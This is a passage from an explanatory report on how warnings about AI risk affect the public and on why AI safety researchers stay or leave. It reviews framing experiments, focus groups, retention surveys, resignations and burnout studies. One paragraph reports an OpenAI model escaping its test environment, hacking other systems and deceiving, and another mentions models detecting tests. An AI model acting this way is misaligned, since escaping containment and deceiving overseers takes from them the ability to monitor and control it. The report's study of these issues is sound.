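A good future with AI may be harder to picture than one with less carbon. Parents already know what a forest or a solar panel looks like. If AI became far more capable than people, someone in 2050 might have a job, a lifespan or even a mind that nobody today can describe. A writer who guesses at the details gives readers something to disbelieve, as happened with the 14-month wait, and a writer who leaves them out has only a word like "flourishing". (The philosopher Jonathan Lear's idea of hope for a good that one can't yet picture comes up later.)

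People also disagree about what a good future would be. Some would love to live to 300, while others think that death gives life its shape. The end of paid work would free some people but take from others the thing they are proudest of. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem by letting "value" mean whatever people care about. That works for a definition, but an illustrator has to choose a particular future to draw. Opponents of political movements use "utopian" as an insult, partly because they expect idealists to make everyone else suffer for the ideal.

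People agree more easily on what to avoid than on what to aim for. A farmer who distrusts all technology and a programmer who hopes to upload her mind to a computer both want their children to survive. A detailed vision of the future could please half the people in a coalition and drive out the rest, so AI safety organisations have good reason to talk mainly about preventing disaster, even if it makes the field sound gloomy.

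The Foresight Institute avoids telling everyone what to want by offering more than one future. Its second scenario relies on decentralised, democratic technology and better defences, and readers can prefer either scenario or neither. Nobody has tested whether a choice of futures motivates people as well as a single one.

People could also picture something nearer than life alongside a friendly superintelligence, which few can imagine. A safety researcher can picture an engineer running her test, and a campaigner can picture a vote in parliament. People with very different ideals could want the same vote. Near goals are also more like those in most studies of mental contrasting, and people can find out within months whether they achieved them. An experiment could randomly assign new safety researchers to picture either a near goal or a distant good future, along with the obstacles to it, and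 then check a year later who was still working.

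## What happens when warnings about AI are written to frighten or to give hope?

Frightening articles about AI make people rate the danger higher, while hopeful ones give them more confidence that regulation would work. Reading about the danger at all seems to affect support for regulation more than the article's tone does. When people choose between several worries about AI, extinction usually comes last. Researchers have hardly studied whether these messages leave people distressed.

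### One danger, three tones

Johanna Roniger ran the most direct test for a master's dissertation at Oxford in 2023 or 2024. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles she had written. In all three, she explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or people lost control of them. The fearful article dealt only with these risks. The hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one started with fear and moved on to hope.

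| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Rating of the existential risk from AI, from 1 to 7 | The fearful article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines | All three articles raised it, with no reliable difference between them |
| Belief that regulation would work | Higher after the hopeful article |
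| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article raised it most |
| Intention to read more about the risks or talk about them in the next six months | The fearful and hopeful articles both raised it slightly |

The fearful article had its clearest effect on extreme answers. Among its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, or about 27 people compared with 6 if the groups were equal in size. The effect would probably have been larger if readers had found the article as credible as the others. The publisher of a warning may also matter, since American and Dutch participants in an earlier test described in *Paper Summary* generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels.

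In Roniger's experiment, the group that read the hopeful article had the highest average support for regulation, but the differences between the three articles could easily be due to chance. Some summaries still report that the hopeful article worked best. With about 300 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two articles only if the effect size (d) was at least 0.23. Most of the hopeful climate messages described earlier had smaller effects than that, so the hopeful article may have a slight advantage or none.

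Roniger's analysis suggests why the articles led to similar levels of support for regulation. People who felt more afraid supported regulation more, and so did people who thought it would work. The fearful article made readers more afraid, while the hopeful article made them more confident that regulation would work. The mixed article didn't outperform both, even though it combined a threat with a remedy, as Witte's model of fear recommends, perhaps because an article that covers both has less room for each.

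Readers who felt more hopeful were less supportive of the pause. As with the good news about emissions described earlier, this may be a sensible response to progress rather than complacency.

The fearful article also made readers slightly keener to learn more, although Witte's model would predict avoidance because the article offered no solution. Readers did, however, feel able to do one thing, which was to read another article. Roniger did not check whether they did.

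A reader of the results pointed out that with only one article per tone, some other difference between the articles might explain the findings. Roniger agreed that the articles differed in other ways, and said this was why she had also asked participants what they felt while reading. Their answers help only a little, because she did not assign the feelings at random. She describes some of the work as exploratory and would like other researchers to check it. She also noticed that Republicans already rated the risk higher but were less supportive of regulation, so frightening them further might not increase their support for it.

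### Which danger should come first?

Roniger's articles were all about catastrophe. Campaigners also have to decide whether to mention catastrophe at all, or to begin with harms people can already see. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

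Of the six themes, jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

These rankings measure which messages people prefer. Trippenbach and colleagues treat them as a measure of how well each theme would mobilise people, but nobody in the test had to do anything. One theme has to come last, even if all 18 messages would get people to sign a petition, or none would. The test also had no control group, so it can't show whether a message about extinction makes people more willing to act than no message at all.

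Jobs are a good example of the problem. People in focus groups cared a great deal about losing their work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore lead more people to take courses than to contact their representatives.

Each theme also had only three messages. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people picked the theme as best about as often as they picked it as worst. One badly worded message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

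A British trial came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, the Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026 and measured how willing they were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 out of 100, while jobs scored 58 and environmental harm 100. The top score of 100 suggests that themes were scored relative to the best one. If so, the 14 doesn't mean that extinction barely moved anyone. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of action than a choice between slogans, but the total doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often.

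The post also compares about 300 people at a London march against extinction risk with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair because signing takes a minute and marching takes most of a day.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings about extinction do badly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience of anything similar. The first reason relies on terror management theory, which has the problems described earlier. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for any of the three in the case of AI. A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely, so they have little reason to sign a petition against it.

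### Making catastrophe believable

If doubt is the obstacle, evidence might help more than a change of tone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Engagious does not name a client, so readers can't tell who commissioned the research or whether they had a stake in the result.

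In the first round, the script used warnings from the heads of AI companies to argue that people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future catastrophes as fearmongering.

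Engagious credits the story with the change, which is plausible, but it had also rewritten other parts of the script. For instance, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and that alone may have made sceptics more willing to listen. Focus groups are also small, and their members influence one another.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including an emergency switch to turn AI off, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants support for these policies may not need to frighten anyone. Fear may still affect how strongly people care, which is harder to judge from a focus group.

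Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which promised that AI would rapidly improve health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these promises. But Engagious called it the "opposition script", and its writer may not have tried very hard to make it persuasive. Roniger's article offered a different kind of hope, that people could reduce the risk.

The success of the Hugging Face story fits with an experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story made readers more concerned, but stories about individual victims did so more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction is difficult to present this way because it would kill everyone and there are no past victims to describe.

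### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

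The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. If all of them were false, about three or four would have looked significant before any correction, so one result that did not recur in a larger sample isn't very worrying.

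This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But part of the critics' argument is about institutions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction stories might still affect funding or regulators' attention. A regulator with a limited number of inspectors has to choose which risks they work on, even if voters worry about all of them.

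The experiments did not measure distress. Of the 19 outcomes Hoes and Gilardi list, the closest is a measure of feelings toward AI in the second experiment, but a person can strongly dislike AI without being distressed by it. A University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, states that the existential texts amplified fears of catastrophe. However, participants rated how likely AI was to cause various harms, or how bad these would be, not how frightened they felt.

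### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, one of its two authors, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event.

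The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

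The audience was far from typical, as 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in 2024. There was no comparison group, and although the survey was anonymous, some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Soares was also helping to evaluate his own talk. Still, asking people before and after is better than asking them only afterwards whether they have changed. Noah Wilson asked only afterwards in a small pilot study, in which 79% of people said they had become more concerned after about three minutes with educational material. Some of them may have been concerned already and wanted to say so.

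Kestin and Soares asked about probability, confidence, priorities, occupation and prior knowledge, but not about distress. Bella, the anxious patient described earlier, became distressed after learning about the problem. The nine newcomers went home thinking a catastrophe was more likely than they had that afternoon, and their confidence in their estimates rose more than other people's. The research on uncertainty doesn't make clear whether a gloomier but firmer belief is easier to live with.

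### After the article

Roniger came closest to measuring distress, since she asked readers about their emotions. But fear while reading is normal and may pass within the hour. Asking whether some readers are still sleeping badly a week later would be a better measure.

An average could easily hide a few seriously upset readers. If the fearful article had seriously upset one reader in a hundred, that would be about three people in Roniger's experiment, too few to visibly change the average. Suppose 5% of people sleep badly in an ordinary week and a frightening article raises this to 6%. Researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the warning reached ten million people, the same increase would mean 100,000 more people sleeping badly.

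Results from the public also can't show how these messages affect people who work on AI risk, who may respond quite differently. Trippenbach and colleagues write that they and others in AI safety "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". The theme that did worst with the public thus recruited much of the field. These people have also heard the arguments many times. At Harvard, 75% of those who already knew a great deal about the subject gave the same estimate after the talk as before, so one more frightening article might hardly affect a safety researcher. What she reads and hears every working day for years is more likely to affect her.

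An organisation that trains AI safety researchers could test this with its weekly newsletter. It could send half of its fellows only the week's alarming results, and the other half the same results with a paragraph on what someone is doing about each. Six months later it could ask both groups how they were sleeping, how much they had got done and whether they planned to stay.

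## Who keeps working on a threatening problem for years, and who leaves?

Most people who train as AI safety researchers seem to stay in the field for at least a few years, though often in temporary posts. Nobody has followed them long enough to say what separates those who stay from those who leave. Studies of older movements suggest that ties to other members help people stay, and that people who can't take a break from the work are more likely to burn out. But most of these studies missed people who had already left.

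### Do 80% really stay?

The MATS training programme has taught more than 527 researchers since late 2021 and reports that 80% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier call for applicants, MATS gave the same figure only for people who had graduated before 2025. That version is more informative about who stays, because recent graduates have hardly had time to leave the field.

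Two older surveys give more detail:

| Whom MATS asked | Still in AI safety | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 72 alumni, in 2024 | 78% | 49% were working or interning, and 29% were doing research independently |
| 18 fellows, about five months after their funded extension | 83% | 61% worked on safety full-time, and 22% did some safety-related work |

Only 46% of MATS alumni answered the 2024 survey, so the true share still in the field could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't answer had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed. But MATS also said it was looking up where each person had gone, which is usually public, so the later figure of 80% may not depend on who answers surveys. Someone outside the programme found a similar figure when he checked more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, though he worked quickly and judged informally who counted as working in AI safety.

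The main objection is that staying may mean moving from one temporary post to another. According to MATS, about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, so a person can count as being in the field for over a year without ever having a job in it. Only one to three of the 18 fellows in the table worked at an established organisation (the MATS retrospective gives both 6% and about 17%). Yet almost all of the 16 fellows who described their plans at the end of the extension had wanted to join an existing safety organisation. One alumnus in the 2024 survey, who had applied for safety jobs for years, wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me".

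The 80% figure is still meaningful despite the objection, since someone who applies for four grants in three years has arguably shown more persistence than someone with a permanent contract, who stays unless she decides to go. But the objection does affect how to interpret departures. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to become an independent researcher, during which the author had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020 and then had to apply for more. The author gives funding as the main requirement for such work and urges readers to stay in the field. A retention figure would count this departure the same way as one by someone who had given up on humanity.

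MATS alumni are also an unusual group. Few applicants get in, and 30% of those surveyed in 2024 said they would have attended without a stipend. Such committed people might have stayed in the field for years regardless of the programme.

### Jacob Coxon and other people who left

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not claim it was fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful systems. He said he was leaving the industry.

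In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He quit over the combination of this pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they can detect tests. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. This makes it hard to argue that he was trying to raise Anthropic's value, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

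People leave jobs that address a threatening problem for at least three reasons, and retention figures don't separate them. Some leave in despair because they think nothing they do will help. Some leave in protest at what their employer is doing, often hoping to put pressure on it. Others leave because they expect to achieve more in a different job.

Coxon's resignation was mainly a protest. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", which would have had little point if he thought the outcome was settled. He also meant to act elsewhere. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* mentions that he was considering independent commentary or a job at an auditing or regulatory body. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon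 to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), he and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, planned to testify to the City Council in October.

If Coxon joins an auditing body, a survey might count him as someone who entered AI safety rather than someone who left, since his previous job was to make models more capable.

A policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 more clearly did so to act elsewhere. The researcher had been there almost three and a half years, and the company had dissolved a team that was preparing for highly capable AI. The researcher told colleagues that the mission of making AI safe was now easier to pursue outside the company. Other departures are hard to classify. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, published his resignation letter, but Gizmodo criticized it in *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* as too vague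 to show what worried him.

Fear doesn't seem to determine who leaves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, but stayed. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. If Marks is right, many of the most worried people have kept working, perhaps because they have more influence, or because they have more money and reputation to lose. According to The News International, Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were making fallback plans and some were thinking of buying rural property.

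Press coverage probably makes leaving in protest seem more common than leaving in despair. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A researcher who concludes that the problem is hopeless has no reason to call a journalist, and may tell her manager only that she is tired. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that people often mistake hopelessness for tiredness, and that many take weeks or months off and come back with the same problem because they were never overworked.

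### Why activists burn out

Paul Gorski, who studies social justice movements, has interviewed several groups of American activists about burnout. He and his colleagues talked to 17 animal rights activists for *Nobody's Paying Me to Cry* (2019), and he talked to 30 racial justice activists for *Fighting Racism, Battling Burnout* (2019). They counted activists as burned out when the stress of the work had made it hard to continue.

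Some of the causes came from the work itself. Activists felt deeply responsible for the suffering they were trying to end, and some faced hostility from opponents. But many also blamed their own movements, describing infighting, colleagues who treated them badly, and a culture that admired self-sacrifice. An activist who took a weekend off could feel that she was letting down the people or animals she was supposed to help.

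AI safety has similar problems. Greenberg's respondents also felt guilty about resting, and therapists have seen friendships end over whether it is acceptable to work at an AI company. If Gorski is right, people could leave an organisation because of how its members treat one another, even if everyone remained hopeful about the cause.

His interviews can't show how common burnout is, because he looked for people who had experienced it. They also can't show that infighting caused it, since activists who never burned out may have had just as many quarrels, and exhausted people may quarrel more. The activists he studied were also trying to end harms that had already happened to someone, and an animal rights activist can at least see one animal rescued, whereas AI safety researchers are mostly trying to prevent harms that haven't happened yet.

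### Belonging to a movement

Extinction Rebellion is a climate movement that began in Britain in 2018 and became known for blocking roads and bridges. Many of its members think that climate change threatens civilisation. Claire Furlong and Vivian Vignoles surveyed about 200 people connected with the movement and found that those who identified more strongly with it took part in it more (*Social Identification in Collective Climate Activism*, 2021).

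This fits the idea that people keep going partly because membership has become part of who they are. But Furlong and Vignoles surveyed everyone only once, so participation may have come before identification. Spending a night in a police cell with other protesters, for example, could easily make someone identify with them. The survey also can't show who was still involved five years later.

The sociologist Doug McAdam had much better data on persistence. For the Freedom Summer project of 1964, civil rights organisations recruited mostly white college students to register Black voters in Mississippi. The work was dangerous, and Ku Klux Klan members murdered three civil rights workers as the project began. McAdam found the original application forms of 720 people who went and 239 who had been accepted but withdrew.

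The students who went and those who stayed at home had been about equally committed to the cause when they applied. But those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had closer ties to other volunteers. It was presumably harder to stay at home if a student's best friend was going.

McAdam contacted applicants again about 20 years later, and 330 answered. The former volunteers were still more politically active than the people who had withdrawn. They also tended to earn less and were less likely to be married. Persistence may have reduced their income and their chances of marrying, or the project may have attracted people who cared less about money and marriage.

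These results are more convincing than a survey of veteran campaigners, because McAdam had a comparison group and everyone's applications from before the summer. But students were not randomly assigned to go to Mississippi, and the ties and experience that led some to go might have kept them active later even without that summer. About two-thirds of the applicants are also missing from the follow-up, and those who had lost interest in politics may have been the hardest to find or the least willing to reply.

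Some MATS alumni describe something similar. One wrote that independent research is gruelling and lonely, and that they would probably be less committed to a career in AI safety without the community they met through the programme. So Chang, the patient who studied AI models far from his colleagues, might be more likely to quit because of isolation than because of his p(doom). This is a guess, since no study has compared the two.

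### Two kinds of passion

The psychologist Robert Vallerand defines passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that a person loves, considers important and spends a lot of time on. In 2003 he and his colleagues distinguished two kinds. People with harmonious passion choose the activity freely, and it fits in with the rest of their lives. People with obsessive passion feel they have to do it, often because their self-esteem or other people's approval depends on it. They find it hard to stop even when the activity damages something else they value.

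Two AI safety researchers could both work 55 hours a week, love what they do, and get the same score on a questionnaire that measures only passion. But one might stop work on Friday and enjoy her sister's birthday, while the other spends a party thinking about an experiment and feels worthless when the experiment fails.

When Vallerand's team questioned 539 students, 84% had an activity they were at least moderately passionate about. For *On the Role of Passion for Work in Burnout* (2010), Vallerand and three colleagues surveyed nurses to see what the two kinds of passion predict at work. They surveyed 97 nurses in France once, and 258 in Quebec twice, six months apart.

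Among nurses in Quebec, those with more obsessive passion later had more conflict between their work and the rest of their lives, and those with more conflict became more burned out. Nurses with more harmonious passion became more satisfied with their work and had less conflict, both of which were associated with less burnout. The nurses were measured twice, which makes it less likely that burnout had changed how they described their passion. Other causes could also explain the results, such as a manager who makes nurses feel they must prove themselves and also gives them exhausting shifts.

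Obsessive passion doesn't necessarily make people quit, though. In one of the 2003 studies, Vallerand's team asked Quebec cyclists about their passion in summer and checked on them in winter, when icy roads make cycling dangerous. Those who were still cycling had reported more obsessive passion than those who had stopped. Someone who can't let go of AI safety might likewise outlast her colleagues while her health and marriage get worse. An organisation that judged its culture only by how many people stayed would miss this harm.

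In Greenberg's survey, 68% of respondents reported difficulty switching off, which sounds like obsessive passion, but his team did not measure passion. Believing that humanity has little time left may also make a healthy passion obsessive. A researcher who used to enjoy puzzles about neural networks could come to feel that every evening off puts lives at risk. Nursing is a fair test of high-stakes work, but nurses hand over to a colleague when their shift ends, whereas many safety researchers feel that nobody will take over from them.

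### When the predicted date passes

Some people worry that those who forecast a catastrophe will keep believing in it whatever happens. They usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago. Martin said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. Festinger's team had observers join the group under false pretences.

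Neither the saucer nor the flood came. According to the book, Martin then announced that the group's faith had saved the world, and her followers, who had previously avoided publicity, began trying to convince everyone else. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people find it unpleasant to hold conflicting beliefs. Followers who had given up jobs and possessions could not easily admit it had been for nothing. Persuading more people would make the belief seem more reasonable.

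He expected this only of believers who were deeply convinced, had done something for the belief that was hard to undo, and had one another's support. The belief also had to be specific enough for events to refute it, and events had to refute it clearly.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed archives to dispute almost the whole story. He found that the group had tried to win converts well before the predicted date and stopped soon after it. Martin took back the prophecy, and the group broke up. The observers also interfered. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken, whom the group took for a spiritual authority, later admitted helping to bring about the events of the final night. Kelly concludes that the book's authors knew its central claims were false.

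If he is right, the believers in the most famous case of doubling down actually gave up. This doesn't refute cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have mostly tested in laboratories. Some groups do survive a failed prophecy. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of a movement that had expected Christ to return in October 1844. In *Prophecy Fails Again* (1962), Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described more than a hundred members of an American church who spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. They came out with their faith intact but did not try to convert anyone. People may abandon a failed forecast, keep it quietly or reinterpret it, and these cases are too few to show which is most likely.

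Forecasts about AI are different because most don't include a specific day. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If everyone is still alive in 2031, that won't disprove their belief, because it was only about what could happen. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that Coxon admires, has a year in its title but describes only one possible course of events.

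A safe year should still change people's minds a little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe every year and that it carries none. If the risk is real, the chance of three safe years in a row is 0.8³, or about 0.51. If there is no risk, it is 1. After three safe years, the probability that the risk is real should therefore fall from 50% to

0.51 / (0.51 + 1) ≈ 34%

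After ten safe years it should be about 10%. But many people expect the danger to begin only once AI becomes much more capable than humans. On that view, safe years before then are weak evidence, and it would be reasonable to keep working through many of them.

But someone who can't bear to be wrong could give the same explanation. The best way to tell the two apart is to check whether they said beforehand what would change their minds. A researcher who wrote in 2026 that she would worry much less if models could run companies for five years without serious incidents has named evidence that would count against her view, even though she gave no date.

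An open-ended forecast may also be harder on people than a dated one. Martin's followers were free to go back to their lives on 22 December. Someone who fears AI has no date after which she can do the same, and her setbacks are more likely to be a failed bill or a more powerful model than a failed prediction.

### The people who aren't there to answer

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from those who remain while ignoring those who left. Nearly all the research on people who work on AI risk could have this bias. Suppose 100 people enter the field and half are in despair. Each year 40% of the despairing people leave, but only 10% of the others do. After three years, about 11 of the despairing people remain, along with 36 of the others. In a survey at that point, 23% of those remaining would be in despair, down from 50% at the start, although nobody's outlook had improved.

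A researcher who compared newcomers with veterans might conclude that experience makes people hopeful, or that the work is good for them, even if the veterans were more hopeful only because less hopeful people had left. Likewise, the 29% of Greenberg's respondents who reported hopelessness or depression could be those who remain from a larger group. The bias can also go the other way. If calm people with good job offers leave while anxious people stay because they feel they have no right to leave, the field will look more anxious than the people who entered it.

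An unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey warns that the 123 respondents are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and advises treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Some answers may also have been coded wrongly, since 94% of one recent group are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a leading AI company.

Interviewing those who left would help, but their answers may have changed since they left. The doctoral student described earlier, who quit his PhD while expecting AI to kill him, felt much better a year later. Someone who interviewed him only then might have concluded that he had left in good spirits.

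Advice on how to last has the same weakness, because only people who lasted are asked for it. A campaigner who has worked against nuclear weapons for 30 years may credit her daily walk, her sense of humour or her faith that people will come to their senses. She may be right, but other campaigners probably had the same habits and faith and still gave up after two years.

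## Can someone who expects failure still have reason to hope and to work?

Someone who thinks humanity will probably not survive AI can still have good reason to work on the problem, because the value of the work depends on how much it improves the odds. That reason weakens when the odds are very low. They can also still hope, since people can hope for things they don't expect. Those who take AI risk seriously disagree about which attitude is best, and some critics think the expectation of failure is itself the problem.

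### Dying with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced that the institute's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. The announcement was partly an April Fools' joke, but the argument was serious. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of survival was so low that doubling it would still leave it close to zero, and that people who cared only about surviving would find it hard to keep going. He therefore proposed a goal they could reach, to improve humanity's odds by any amount and take pride in that.

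Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, which are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction. A 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. A project that doubles the odds adds the same amount of dignity whether they start at 1 to 99 or 1 to 1. Accepting death calmly adds none, because it doesn't help anyone survive.

Yudkowsky also warned against planning only for convenient worlds. Suppose a researcher's plan will work only if AI progress stalls for ten years. She may reason that everyone is doomed otherwise, so she might as well assume a stall. Yudkowsky objected that people who do this rarely stop at one assumption. If she makes five, each with an even chance of being true, she is planning for a world with about a 3% chance of being real. He thought that if humanity did survive, it would be because people had kept working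 in the world they actually saw and were ready when something went unexpectedly well.

Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, finds this framing depressing because it centres on dying. He doubts that it would help him improve the odds, even if Yudkowsky is right about everything else. His alternative comes from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. She should play as if she will draw it. One reader objected that this works only if she knows all her outs, and nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. Without one, someone playing to an out could easily end up planning around convenient assumptions.

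One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said that aiming for dignity felt like giving up and that he would not work nearly as hard for it. Another said that the essay, along with a technical report, had finally convinced him to work on AI safety. A colleague of Yudkowsky's suggested that people try several attitudes and keep whichever works for them. This is reasonable advice, since nobody has tested which attitude keeps people working.

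### What is effort worth when the odds are low?

Suppose that survival has value V and that a project raises its probability from p to p + d. The project is then worth

V × (p + d) − V × p = V × d

The starting probability, p, cancels out, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Low odds are therefore no reason to stop working, as long as the work still raises the chance of survival by the same amount.

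But it may not make the same difference. Suppose instead that a given amount of effort always moves the log odds by the same amount, which would make Yudkowsky's unit a natural one. If x is the log odds, the probability of survival is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Its slope is p(1 − p), the same expression that measured uncertainty in the experiment with electric shocks. The slope is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1%. A small effort therefore raises the probability of survival only about one twenty-fifth as much at 1% as at 50%. The table shows what happens when a project improves the odds by a tenth:

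| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10.89% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 52.38% | 2.38 |
| 90% | 90.83% | 0.83 |
| 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 |

On these assumptions, someone who is 99% sure that humanity will survive has as little reason to work as someone who is 99% sure that it won't, because they can add no more to the chance of survival. Yudkowsky seems to have followed this rule. He wrote that he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

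Whether one twenty-fifth is still enough depends on the stakes. A hypothetical researcher whose whole career improves the odds of survival by one part in 100,000 can expect to save about 20,000 lives if the chance of survival is 50%, counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today. If the chance is 1%, she can expect to save about 800, which is still an excellent reason to do the work. If it is one in a million, the figure is 0.08, and she would do more good in a job where she could expect to save even one life. The size of her contribution is invented, but a smaller one would only raise the chance of survival below which she should do something else. Well above that threshold, she might already do more good by working on another danger, such as pandemics, where the odds are better.

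Not all work fits the logistic curve. Some projects improve something that every route to survival needs, such as the willingness of AI companies to act on a failed safety test. Such a project rarely makes the difference when other things are likely to go wrong anyway, so its value shrinks as p does. A backup plan matters only if everything else fails, so its value rises as p falls. A plan with a 0.1% chance of working by itself adds 0.05 percentage points when p is 50% and 0.099 when p is 1%. Pessimists should therefore look for work that doesn't depend on everyone else succeeding. Such work may be hard to find, since whatever makes the problem so difficult probably makes backup plans difficult too.

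The table can also make early work look worse than it is. Suppose ten projects each double the odds, starting from a 0.1% chance of survival. Together they raise it to about 51%. The first project adds only 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds about 17, but the tenth would have achieved very little without the first nine. This is the best argument for counting in log odds, though it assumes that other people will do the rest, and if nobody does, the first project was worth only 0.1 points.

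A pessimist should also allow for being wrong. Say she puts the chance of survival at 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that her more optimistic colleagues are right to put it at 50%. About three-quarters of the expected benefit of her work then comes from the possibility that they are right. She has given that possibility a weight and can check whether the weight is reasonable, so she isn't just planning for a convenient world. The researcher with five assumptions, by contrast, has lost track of how unlikely they are together.

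### Working without guilt

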